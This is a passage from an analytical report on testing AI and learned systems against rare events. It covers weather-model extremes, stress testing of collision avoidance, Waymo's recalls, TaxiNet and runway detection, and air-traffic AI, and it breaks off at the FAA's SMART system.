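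Part of this result may come from the choice of test cases. The AI models in the comparison give a single forecast, and training to reduce the squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. The average is 39 °C. If a tester looks only at days that reached 42 °C, a forecast of 39 °C is always 3 °C too low, although the forecaster made no mistake. Selecting more extreme days makes the apparent error larger. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because testing only on extreme events favours forecasters who always predict them.

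Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran checks that also counted false alarms, in which HRES still did better. But the ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the AI models generally win when the score penalises false alarms more than misses, and that all the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

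Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread indicates how likely each outcome is. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

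(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Three days ahead, the score was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen.

| Forecast system | Share of record heat above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble after a standard statistical correction | 9–16% |
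| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

The corrected physics-based ensemble, a simple baseline, matched the AI models on this measure, so their advantage over the uncorrected ensemble is not evidence that they are especially good at handling unprecedented heat. The AI models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble, which predicted records too often. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, both AI models again beat the uncorrected ensemble, but 50–52% of the record temperatures at the stations were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles.

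Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, sorted the events by severity, measured as how far each one exceeded the local record in units of the normal year-to-year variation, and tested four AI ensembles. For heat, the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with severity. In two-day forecasts, their scores were 18–34% better at the record itself and 55–62% better at two units beyond it. The results for wind were less consistent. One small model, GenCast-mini, was worse than the physics-based ensemble at every level, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds in longer forecasts.

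The largest figure for heat should be read with care because only 28 cases went that far beyond the record. At this level, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better overall than the physics-based ensemble but 18% worse on those 28 cases. The ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, which improved its score when the heat arrived but also produced many false alarms. Both scores are needed because the overall score accounts for false alarms, while the score on the 28 cases matters most to people who have to prepare for extreme heat.

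The answers used to test a system are also uncertain for extreme events. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but Wessel and colleagues found only 317,268 in both. Some rankings reversed when they changed the dataset used as the truth. An airline that tests a system on rare events may have the same difficulty if two investigators would classify an event differently.

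In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025. FGN's peak winds were too weak in short and medium-range forecasts, while the ensemble's were closer to the reference. FGN may have learned this error from the ERA5 data it was trained on, which also underestimates these winds.

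WeatherNext Cyclones appears to do better on strength as well. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those that leading operational models issued a day or more later. Its developers added a worldwide database of past cyclones to the training data. This is a sensible way to improve forecasts of a known hazard, but it requires past examples of that hazard.

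The newer comparisons do not contradict the Chicago experiment, because none of them removed the severe events from training. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record-breaking event in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly for this reason. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that case. The evidence supports trusting a model some way beyond the local record where its training data include similar events from other places, but does not yet show that a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its data.

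### Consequences for flight planning

Airlines use forecasts to choose routes, fuel loads and alternate airports, so an airline can depend on an AI weather model without installing any AI on its aircraft. Suppose a planner expects a 60-knot headwind on a flight of 3,000 nautical miles at an airspeed of 480 knots. The flight should take 3,000/420, or 7.14 hours. If the headwind is really 100 knots, it takes 3,000/380, or 7.89 hours, and an aircraft that burns six tonnes of fuel an hour needs about 4.5 tonnes more. Aircraft carry reserve fuel for such errors, but if a model underestimates the strongest winds, flights use up that reserve on the days when the crew may also have to divert.

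The record comparisons cover temperature and wind near the ground, so they are more relevant to airports than to cruising flight. Hot air is thinner, which reduces lift and engine thrust, so an aircraft can safely carry less weight at take-off. In the earlier example, a planner who sees only the average of 39 °C might load an aircraft that can take off safely at up to 41 °C. An ensemble would show a one in four chance of the temperature exceeding that limit. However, the station results mean that planners cannot safely treat the hottest forecast in the ensemble as the worst case.

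Cyclone forecasts need similar caution. If a model predicts a storm's track well but its peak wind badly, a planner using it may route the flight around the storm correctly but keep an alternate airport where the wind will be too strong for landing. The planner can reduce this risk by comparing the AI forecast with a physics-based one, and by asking the supplier for the model's errors on the strongest storms instead of its global average error.

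### Predictions of equipment failure

Maintenance systems also have few failures to learn from, because operators replace most parts long before they fail. Many researchers therefore build physical knowledge into the model. They can train it on simulated wear, design it so that its predictions cannot break a physical law, or penalise implausible answers, such as a shrinking crack, during training.

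*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of this approach. The studies consistently report better predictions than conventional baselines, but most concern lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and most of the solutions are specific to one problem. The review lists poor generalisation among the weaknesses that physical knowledge is supposed to fix, and concludes that there isn't enough evidence for claims of improvement on some of them.

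If a developer claims that physics lets a model predict a new type of failure, the natural test is to leave one type, such as corrosion, out of the training data and test the model on it. A lower error on familiar kinds of wear would not be enough to support this claim. A suitable baseline would be a fixed replacement interval based on the part's average life. The testers should also keep all the data from one engine in either the training set or the test set, since vibration recorded from the same worn bearing on consecutive days will look almost identical.

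### Searching a simulator for failures

A held-out event test needs events that have happened at least once. There have been very few aircraft collisions, so engineers search for failures in simulation instead. The main example is ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is the successor to TCAS, which airliners have used for decades. Engineers search for near mid-air collisions, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines one as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

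According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers commonly generate many random encounters from a statistical model of air traffic and count the failures. This becomes slow when failures are rare. Suppose a near-collision occurs only if the other pilot manoeuvres the wrong way and the warning arrives late, and that these two events are independent and each happen in one encounter in 1,000. A million simulated encounters would then produce one near-collision on average, and might well produce none.

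Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated failure counts for

weight = (real probability of the conditions)/(probability used in the simulation)

If the engineers make each of the two problems occur half the time, about 250 of 1,000 simulated encounters will contain both and end in a near-collision. Each of these has a weight of (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.000004. The estimated probability is therefore

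(250 × 0.000004)/1,000 = 0.000001

which is correct. The typical error of this estimate is about 5%, and ordinary random simulation would need more than 300 million encounters to match it.

The method works this well only if the engineers know which conditions to make more common. Suppose a faulty altitude report also causes a near-collision, and occurs once in 100,000 encounters. The true failure rate is then about 11 in a million. If the engineers leave altitude errors at their normal frequency, there is a 99% chance that none will appear in the 1,000 simulations. They will then still estimate one in a million instead of 11, with an apparent error of about 5%.

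Adaptive stress testing reduces the need to guess. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances in the simulation and receives a better score the closer it comes to a likely failure. In the formulation for ACAS X, it controls the random numbers that drive the models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, so it does not need to know how the simulator works inside. A run that ends without a near-collision receives an infinite penalty. Otherwise the score is essentially

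log P(step 1) + log P(step 2) + … + log P(last step)

where P is the probability of what happens at each step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score belongs to the most likely sequence that ends in failure. For example, three disturbances with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/50 have a combined probability of one in 10,000 and score −4 (with logarithms to base 10). A single disturbance with a probability of one in 100,000 scores −5. The program therefore prefers the three modest disturbances, a combination that an engineer looking for one dramatic fault might miss.

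*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers applied this to prototypes of ACAS X obtained from the FAA. They searched encounters between two and three aircraft and passed the results to the development team. They also ran a differential search, which looks for situations where the new system fails and TCAS does not. This comparison is useful to a buyer because a new system can be safer on average and still fail in situations that the old one handled.

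### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds a failure, engineers have a concrete case to examine, although they still have to check that it could happen outside the simulator. It is much harder to interpret a search that finds nothing. According to the 2025 review, these techniques do not necessarily cover every possible scenario, so they do not guarantee the system's performance.

The search program may have stopped too early or kept trying variations of one unpromising idea. Testers can check for this by planting a known fault in a copy of the system and measuring how often the program finds it. This shows how well the program finds faults like the planted one, but other faults may be harder to find.

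Test results also depend on how failure is defined. Two aircraft that pass 110 feet apart vertically do not count as a near mid-air collision, so a search could find no failures even if the system often left almost no margin. Testers should therefore report the smallest separation the search found as well as the number of failures.

Testers also cannot apply the rule of three to the number of guided runs, because each run depends on the earlier ones. A million random encounters without a near-collision would support a failure rate below about three in a million, but only for traffic that resembles the encounter model. If that model was built from records of airliners, the result is little evidence of how the system would handle a swarm of delivery drones.

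Mathematical verification can close some of these gaps. Researchers compressed the large decision tables of ACAS X into neural networks, which were among the first to be analyzed with methods that try to prove a property for every input in a stated range. A proof might show, for instance, that the network never advises a descent when the other aircraft is close below, but it would still depend on the altitude report being right. If the simulator and the proof both leave out faulty altitude reports, more computing time or a more thorough proof will not show how the system responds to one.

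## Checking the record of driverless cars with unexpected events

Driverless taxis on public roads encounter conditions every day that engineers leave out of their simulators. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is about 11 million hours, far more than any learned system has spent controlling aircraft in routine service. When a car handles something badly, the company can study the recording, change the software and send a new version to the whole fleet within weeks. Road fleets are therefore the best available test of whether developers can fix rare failures by retraining a system on what it encounters.

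### What the crash figures cover

In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers for 11 types of crash (Kusano et al., 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). Waymo has since extended the analysis to 220.6 million miles. Its crash data come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human baseline comes from police reports and traffic data for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and corrects for injury crashes that people never report.

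| Severity of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83–99% |

The intervals assume that Waymo's crash count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events, and that the human rate is exact. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human rate.

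The evidence on injuries is strong. The result for serious injuries is also clear, although it is based on three crashes and leaves out any whose police report Waymo could not obtain in time. The figures do not show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused two or three deaths over this distance. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would only show a rate below about 1.4 per 100 million miles.

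The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's main cities have no significant snow. The human baseline includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison measures Waymo's effect on today's traffic, not how Waymo compares with a careful driver. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo supplies voluntarily.

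The main weakness of the totals for judging unfamiliar events is that common situations dominate them. Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for 327 of the 707 injury crashes that Waymo avoided. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the table.

### Two early accidents

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made the system wait one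 second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who should have stepped in, was looking at her phone. The failure began in perception and prediction, and the braking delay and the driver's inattention made it worse.

The Cruise accident in San Francisco in October 2023 involved a less likely combination of events. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to move the car out of traffic after such an impact. The perception error came first, but the dragging injury resulted from a safety manoeuvre whose designers had assumed that nobody would be under the car.

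### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars park.

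A single dark signal was familiar, and the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The number of cars that needed help at once was new, so the main fault lay in remote support. For example, if 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. Cars that call at random times hardly wait, but if 400 call at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. The cars will send fewer requests, which will shorten the queue but also remove checks on their judgement. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the roads and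 cut the mobile network that carries the requests.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove past it too early. Waymo says its fleet meets school buses thousands of times a week, so they are not rare for these cars.

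NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August. An existing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The fault therefore lay in prediction and in the rule that set whether waiting for the bus or not blocking it came first. The update had created an unfamiliar combination of new predictions and an existing feature. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, but those miles were evidence about earlier versions of the software.

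The first known incident took place on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week in that period, according to NHTSA, or about 16 million miles between the first incident and the end of the installation. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

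*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by January 2026. At least four had occurred since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

One of the later cases had a different cause, human error. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Retraining the car on pictures of buses would not have corrected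 the worker's answer, but engineers could stop the car from acting on a "No" that conflicts with its camera data.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have lowered the rate of violations, since the period after it is much longer than the eight weeks before. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

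The update most likely removed one cause of illegal passing and left others. Testing a developer's claim that retraining fixes rare failures requires comparing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after each update. Neither Waymo's recall report nor its public statements about the buses give that figure.

### Floods and construction zones in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads, so the fault was in the rule for responding, not in perception. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of such floods while it developed a permanent one. This did not fully solve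 the problem. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars had entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Waymo World Model can simulate flooded streets, but this evidently did not ensure that the cars responded to them safely.

Construction zones on freeways caused more persistent trouble. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone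 and sometimes gave higher priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered another active construction zone, on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

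The construction-zone case is stronger evidence against quick fixes than the school-bus case. Waymo had recordings of at least 13 similar incidents, knew two causes and had changed both its software and its operating procedures, yet the same kind of failure returned within five months. Construction zones vary in their cones, signs, lighting and layout, so a car that behaved correctly at the recorded sites could still fail at the next one.

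### What carries over to aviation

Waymo's record shows that a system can be much safer than people on average and still repeatedly mishandle particular situations. An aviation buyer should therefore ask for results on named types of event as well as the overall accident rate. The buyer should also examine what the system does after it detects something unusual. In the flood, the power cut and the January bus incident, the car noticed the unusual condition, but a rule or the exchange with a remote worker then failed. Aircraft systems that ask a pilot or a ground operator for help could fail in the same way.

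Driverless cars are least comparable to airliners in how they can respond to an unexpected event. A car can usually brake, which reduces the harm even if it doesn't prevent a collision. When a child ran into a Waymo car's path near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to a company statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). She had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the location. An airliner cannot stop in the air. After a failure over the ocean, it may have to fly for two or three more hours to reach a runway, and the faulty system may affect it throughout. Even on the road, stopping or pulling over can cause harm. Cars that stopped during the power cut blocked streets, and the Cruise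 car caused the worst part of its accident by moving aside.

Aviation also offers far fewer chances to learn. Waymo could study a dozen bus violations because none hurt anyone. If a learned system controls an aircraft, its first serious mistake may cause a crash. Learning from harmless errors is more realistic for advisory systems, because a crew can reject and report bad suggestions. Updates also take longer, because a manufacturer generally needs a regulator's approval before it changes safety-critical software on an airliner. An unsafe behaviour that persisted for eight weeks on the road could persist much longer in the air unless the operator grounded the aircraft or switched the system off.

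An airline would also take longer to measure an improvement. At the human baseline rate, Waymo's cars would have had 863 injury crashes, enough to make a large reduction obvious. A fleet of 100 airliners, each making four flights a day, would need about 16 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate was below the 2025 average of 1.32 per million flights. That average also reflects trained crews, whereas Waymo's comparison is with everyone who drives.

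Small delivery drones are more like driverless cars than airliners are. They make short flights in large numbers, and many can hover or land within a minute or two. A drone operator could therefore collect evidence on rare events much as Waymo does, but that evidence would be of little use in judging an airliner, which flies faster and higher and can't land wherever it is.

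## Finding where unfamiliar events still cause failures in aviation

Waymo can learn about its cars' weaknesses from thousands of encounters on public roads. Learned systems have no comparable record in aviation, so developers look for weaknesses mainly in simulators and small trials. A failure in a simulator proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often it would matter in service. Other risks are only plausible, meaning that an engineer can explain how they would arise but has no evidence that they have. Buyers need to distinguish demonstrated weaknesses from plausible risks because the uses of AI in aviation differ widely in how much harm a mistake could do and who would notice it in time.

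### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, keeps an aircraft on the centreline as it taxis along a runway. A neural network receives pictures from a camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers: p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway's. *SAVER* (2024), a paper on checking neural networks, gives the rule that turns these estimates into a steering angle:

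φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the rule steers it back by 8.1 degrees. The rule cannot check the network's estimates. If the estimate of p is always 3 metres too high, the aircraft settles 3 metres to the other side of the line and stays there, because the estimate is then zero and the rule makes no further correction.

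The system performs well in ordinary conditions. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline. After 20 seconds it was 0.29 metres away on average and 1.015 metres at most. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to stay within 1.5 metres. By the rule of three, 400 successes support a failure rate below 0.75% in those conditions. The runs give little evidence about skid marks, puddles or spots of paint, which the controller also has to handle, according to the stress-testing paper.

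Random runs can also miss failures that occur only from particular starting points. If one start in 1,000 leads off the runway, 400 random runs have a 67% chance of missing it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) instead works backwards from the positions that count as off the runway, calculating every starting position and heading from which the network would steer the aircraft there.

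Which starting points lead to failure depends on the lighting. In the morning, a runway marking caused the network to fail from some starting points. When the marking was not visible, the aircraft completed its run. At 9 pm the marking no longer caused trouble, so there were fewer of these failures. But from another starting point, the network steered the aircraft off the runway at night but not in the morning. An average over all starting points could therefore show little difference between morning and night, even though the failures begin from different points.

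It is also hard to guess which details matter. A team at Berkeley tested a version of TaxiNet for Boeing without knowing at first which pictures Boeing had used to train it. The team added a tyre mark to the simulated runway, then removed the mark from the tests after finding that its effect was negligible. A tyre mark seems just as likely to confuse a network as a painted marking, so an expert's list of hazards may include harmless details and miss one that causes failures.

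Poor image quality is another weakness. *SAVER* describes a test in which random noise corrupted every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and taxied 100 metres at 5 metres per second. Its probability of getting within 1 metre of the line was below the required 90%. The 1-metre limit is stricter than Boeing's 1.5 metres and the 2 metres used in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). An aircraft 1.2 metres from the line would fail the first test and pass the other two, so a buyer can't directly compare results that use different limits. These papers also tested different versions of the network.

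The 2020 paper on assurance has a useful approach to unfamiliar conditions. It treats "clear morning" and overcast weather as separate environments and uses simulated runs to estimate the probability of staying within the limit in each. It also compares networks that have the same architecture but were trained on data from different environments. A buyer who receives one figure per environment can see which conditions the developer has covered.

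The severity of a failure depends largely on speed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. If the centreline markings are hidden, the aircraft may drift too far from the line and then leave the runway. An aircraft pointing 5 degrees off course takes about 23 seconds to drift 10 metres sideways at TaxiNet's test speed of 5 metres per second, but about 9 seconds at 25 knots. A pilot who is watching can brake in either case, so the greater danger is that the pilot has stopped watching after hundreds of uneventful runs. At taxi speed, leaving the runway is more likely to damage the aircraft than to kill anyone.

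All of these failures occurred in simulation. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also aims to detect, during operation, the images that cause them, so that the aircraft can respond before it reaches the edge.

### Finding the runway during an approach

A mistake during landing leaves less time to recover and can do more harm. Developers usually split the task of calculating the aircraft's position from an image into three steps. A network finds the runway and draws a box around it, a second step locates the runway's corners inside the box, and a third calculates the position from those corners. If the network draws the box around the wrong runway, the later steps can work correctly and still give a position relative to that runway.

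Real training images are scarce, especially of bad conditions. *LARD* (2023), an open dataset for runway detection, therefore consists mainly of synthetic images, with a smaller set taken from real landing videos and labelled by hand.

The clearest evidence on lighting comes from a private set of real images. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained detectors for Airbus on real daytime pictures, on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, or on both. They then tested them on 200 real daytime pictures and 200 real night pictures from eight airports that were not in the training data. Their measure was average precision, which depends on how well the predicted box overlaps the true one:

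overlap = (area that both boxes share)/(total area that the boxes cover)

Two boxes of 100 by 40 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, share 3,200 of the 4,800 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.67. The score averages results over ten required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, and the shifted box would pass four of them. A low score can therefore mean inaccurate boxes as well as missed runways.

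| Training images | Score on real daytime pictures | Score on real night pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all daytime | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both sets, with extra training to make the network represent real and synthetic runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The score of the detector trained only on real daytime pictures fell by three-quarters at night. In a night picture that Chigot and colleagues chose as typical, it drew no box, while the other detectors found the runway. A box in the wrong place would be more dangerous, because another part of the system can easily detect that a box is missing.

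Synthetic night images raised the night score by about 28 points, which is strong evidence that a simulator can help with a condition engineers know about. The best detector still scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the night images, because the synthetic set covered 199 airports and the real training set only 19. The night test did not include a detector trained on synthetic daytime images alone, which might also have improved at night because it had seen more runways.

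The test pictures came from only eight airports, and pictures of the same airport tend to look alike. The half-point differences between the last three night scores are therefore too small to show that any one method is better.

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) enlarged the open dataset to about 110,000 images of 260 busy airports. The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new images come from three map services and two flight simulators. The researchers reserved about half of the airports for testing, so a detector cannot do well by remembering a place. They also trained detectors with one image source left out, to measure how far a detector depends on the look of a particular simulator. A good result on this test would not show that the detector works with a real camera.

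The dataset includes only good weather, because some of the sources cannot produce night scenes or bad weather. Bougacha and colleagues also dropped airports with poor satellite pictures, required every runway to have standard threshold markings, and discarded images in which markings were missing or badly degraded. These exclusions are reasonable for a benchmark that needs exact labels, but a high score on it would not be evidence that a system works on runways whose markings are worn, newly repainted or under snow.

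Image resolution is another limit. The images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a 60-degree field of view, so a runway 45 metres wide takes up fewer than seven pixels at 6,000 metres, the furthest distance in the dataset. An error of one pixel corresponds to almost seven metres at that distance, and to about 30 centimetres at the nearest distance, 280 metres before the runway threshold. At 280 metres, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second is only four seconds from the threshold, and the dataset does not cover those four seconds or the touchdown.

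A pilot who can see the runway would probably catch a gross error early in the approach. Fog or glare may obscure the runway for both the pilot and the camera, so the check has to come from something that does not depend on visible light, such as a radio landing aid. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also test runtime monitors for runway detection. If the crew relied on the camera close to the ground, an undetected error could be catastrophic. The evidence here includes no such accident, so this remains a plausible risk, whereas tests have shown that accuracy falls at night.

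### Predicting and controlling air traffic

Traffic models estimate how many aircraft will enter each sector (the block of airspace one team of controllers handles) and when. The pandemic was an extreme distribution shift for these models because in April 2020 airlines operated little more than a tenth as many flights in Europe as a year earlier.

The accuracy of a model trained on 2019 data would depend on its inputs when traffic fell in 2020. For example, a sector might normally receive 40 aircraft an hour on a weekday morning but have received only five in April 2020. A model that relies on the calendar would still predict about 40, while one that counts filed flight plans would come much closer, because airlines do not file plans for flights they have cancelled. The second model's predicted arrival times could still be wrong, because controllers can let pilots fly more directly than usual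 when there is little traffic. If this shortens a route from 420 nautical miles to 400, an aircraft flying at 450 knots arrives almost three minutes early.

Predicting too few aircraft can overload a controller, while predicting too many mostly wastes capacity. The risk of overload grows when traffic returns, because a model retrained on the quiet months might expect five aircraft in an hour when 20 arrive. Testers should therefore train a model on data up to the end of 2019 and score it separately on the collapse in traffic, the quiet period and the recovery. A suitable baseline is the number of flights at the same hour a week earlier. This baseline catches up with a change in traffic within a week, so a learned model that does worse should not be described as adaptive.

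Controllers would usually notice a wrong count by comparing it with their radar displays, and could limit the number of aircraft entering the sector. They would have much less time to correct an AI system that instructs aircraft directly. Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that do this in a digital twin, a simulation of UK airspace. The project's tests draw on the exercises that trainee controllers must pass.

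Using an established exam is sensible because controllers already agree on what counts as a good answer. But the exam was designed for people, who bring knowledge from outside the course. A trainee who has never practised handling a passenger's medical emergency still understands why that aircraft should land first. An agent may have learned nothing about medical emergencies, so the same mark is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar events than it would be for a person.

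Recorded traffic also contains very few situations in which nobody acted in time, because controllers normally separate aircraft long before they come close. Testers can fill part of this gap with a digital twin by removing the controllers' instructions from a recorded day and letting the agent solve the conflicts. They can also close a block of airspace, delay a pilot's reply or make an aircraft deviate from an instruction.

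An emergency descent is a good test because it breaks the usual assumption that aircraft stay at their assigned altitudes. After losing cabin pressure, an airliner might descend from 35,000 to 10,000 feet in about four minutes. Aircraft are commonly stacked 1,000 feet apart, so the airliner could pass through more than 20 levels. The agent would have to move other traffic out of the airliner's path without waiting for the crew to explain.

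If the agent failed, a human controller could take over, and collision-avoidance equipment on the aircraft would provide another layer of protection. The controller might need time to understand traffic that the agent had arranged, so a useful test would measure how quickly the controller regains control as well as how often the agent makes a mistake. A collision caused by such an agent is plausible but has not happened in service.

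### SMART and the dispute over its testing

Traffic-flow planners work further ahead, deciding which routes flights should take and when they should leave so that too many do not reach the same place at once. On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for this work at the three main Washington airports. Air Space Intelligence, a relatively small software company, supplies it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

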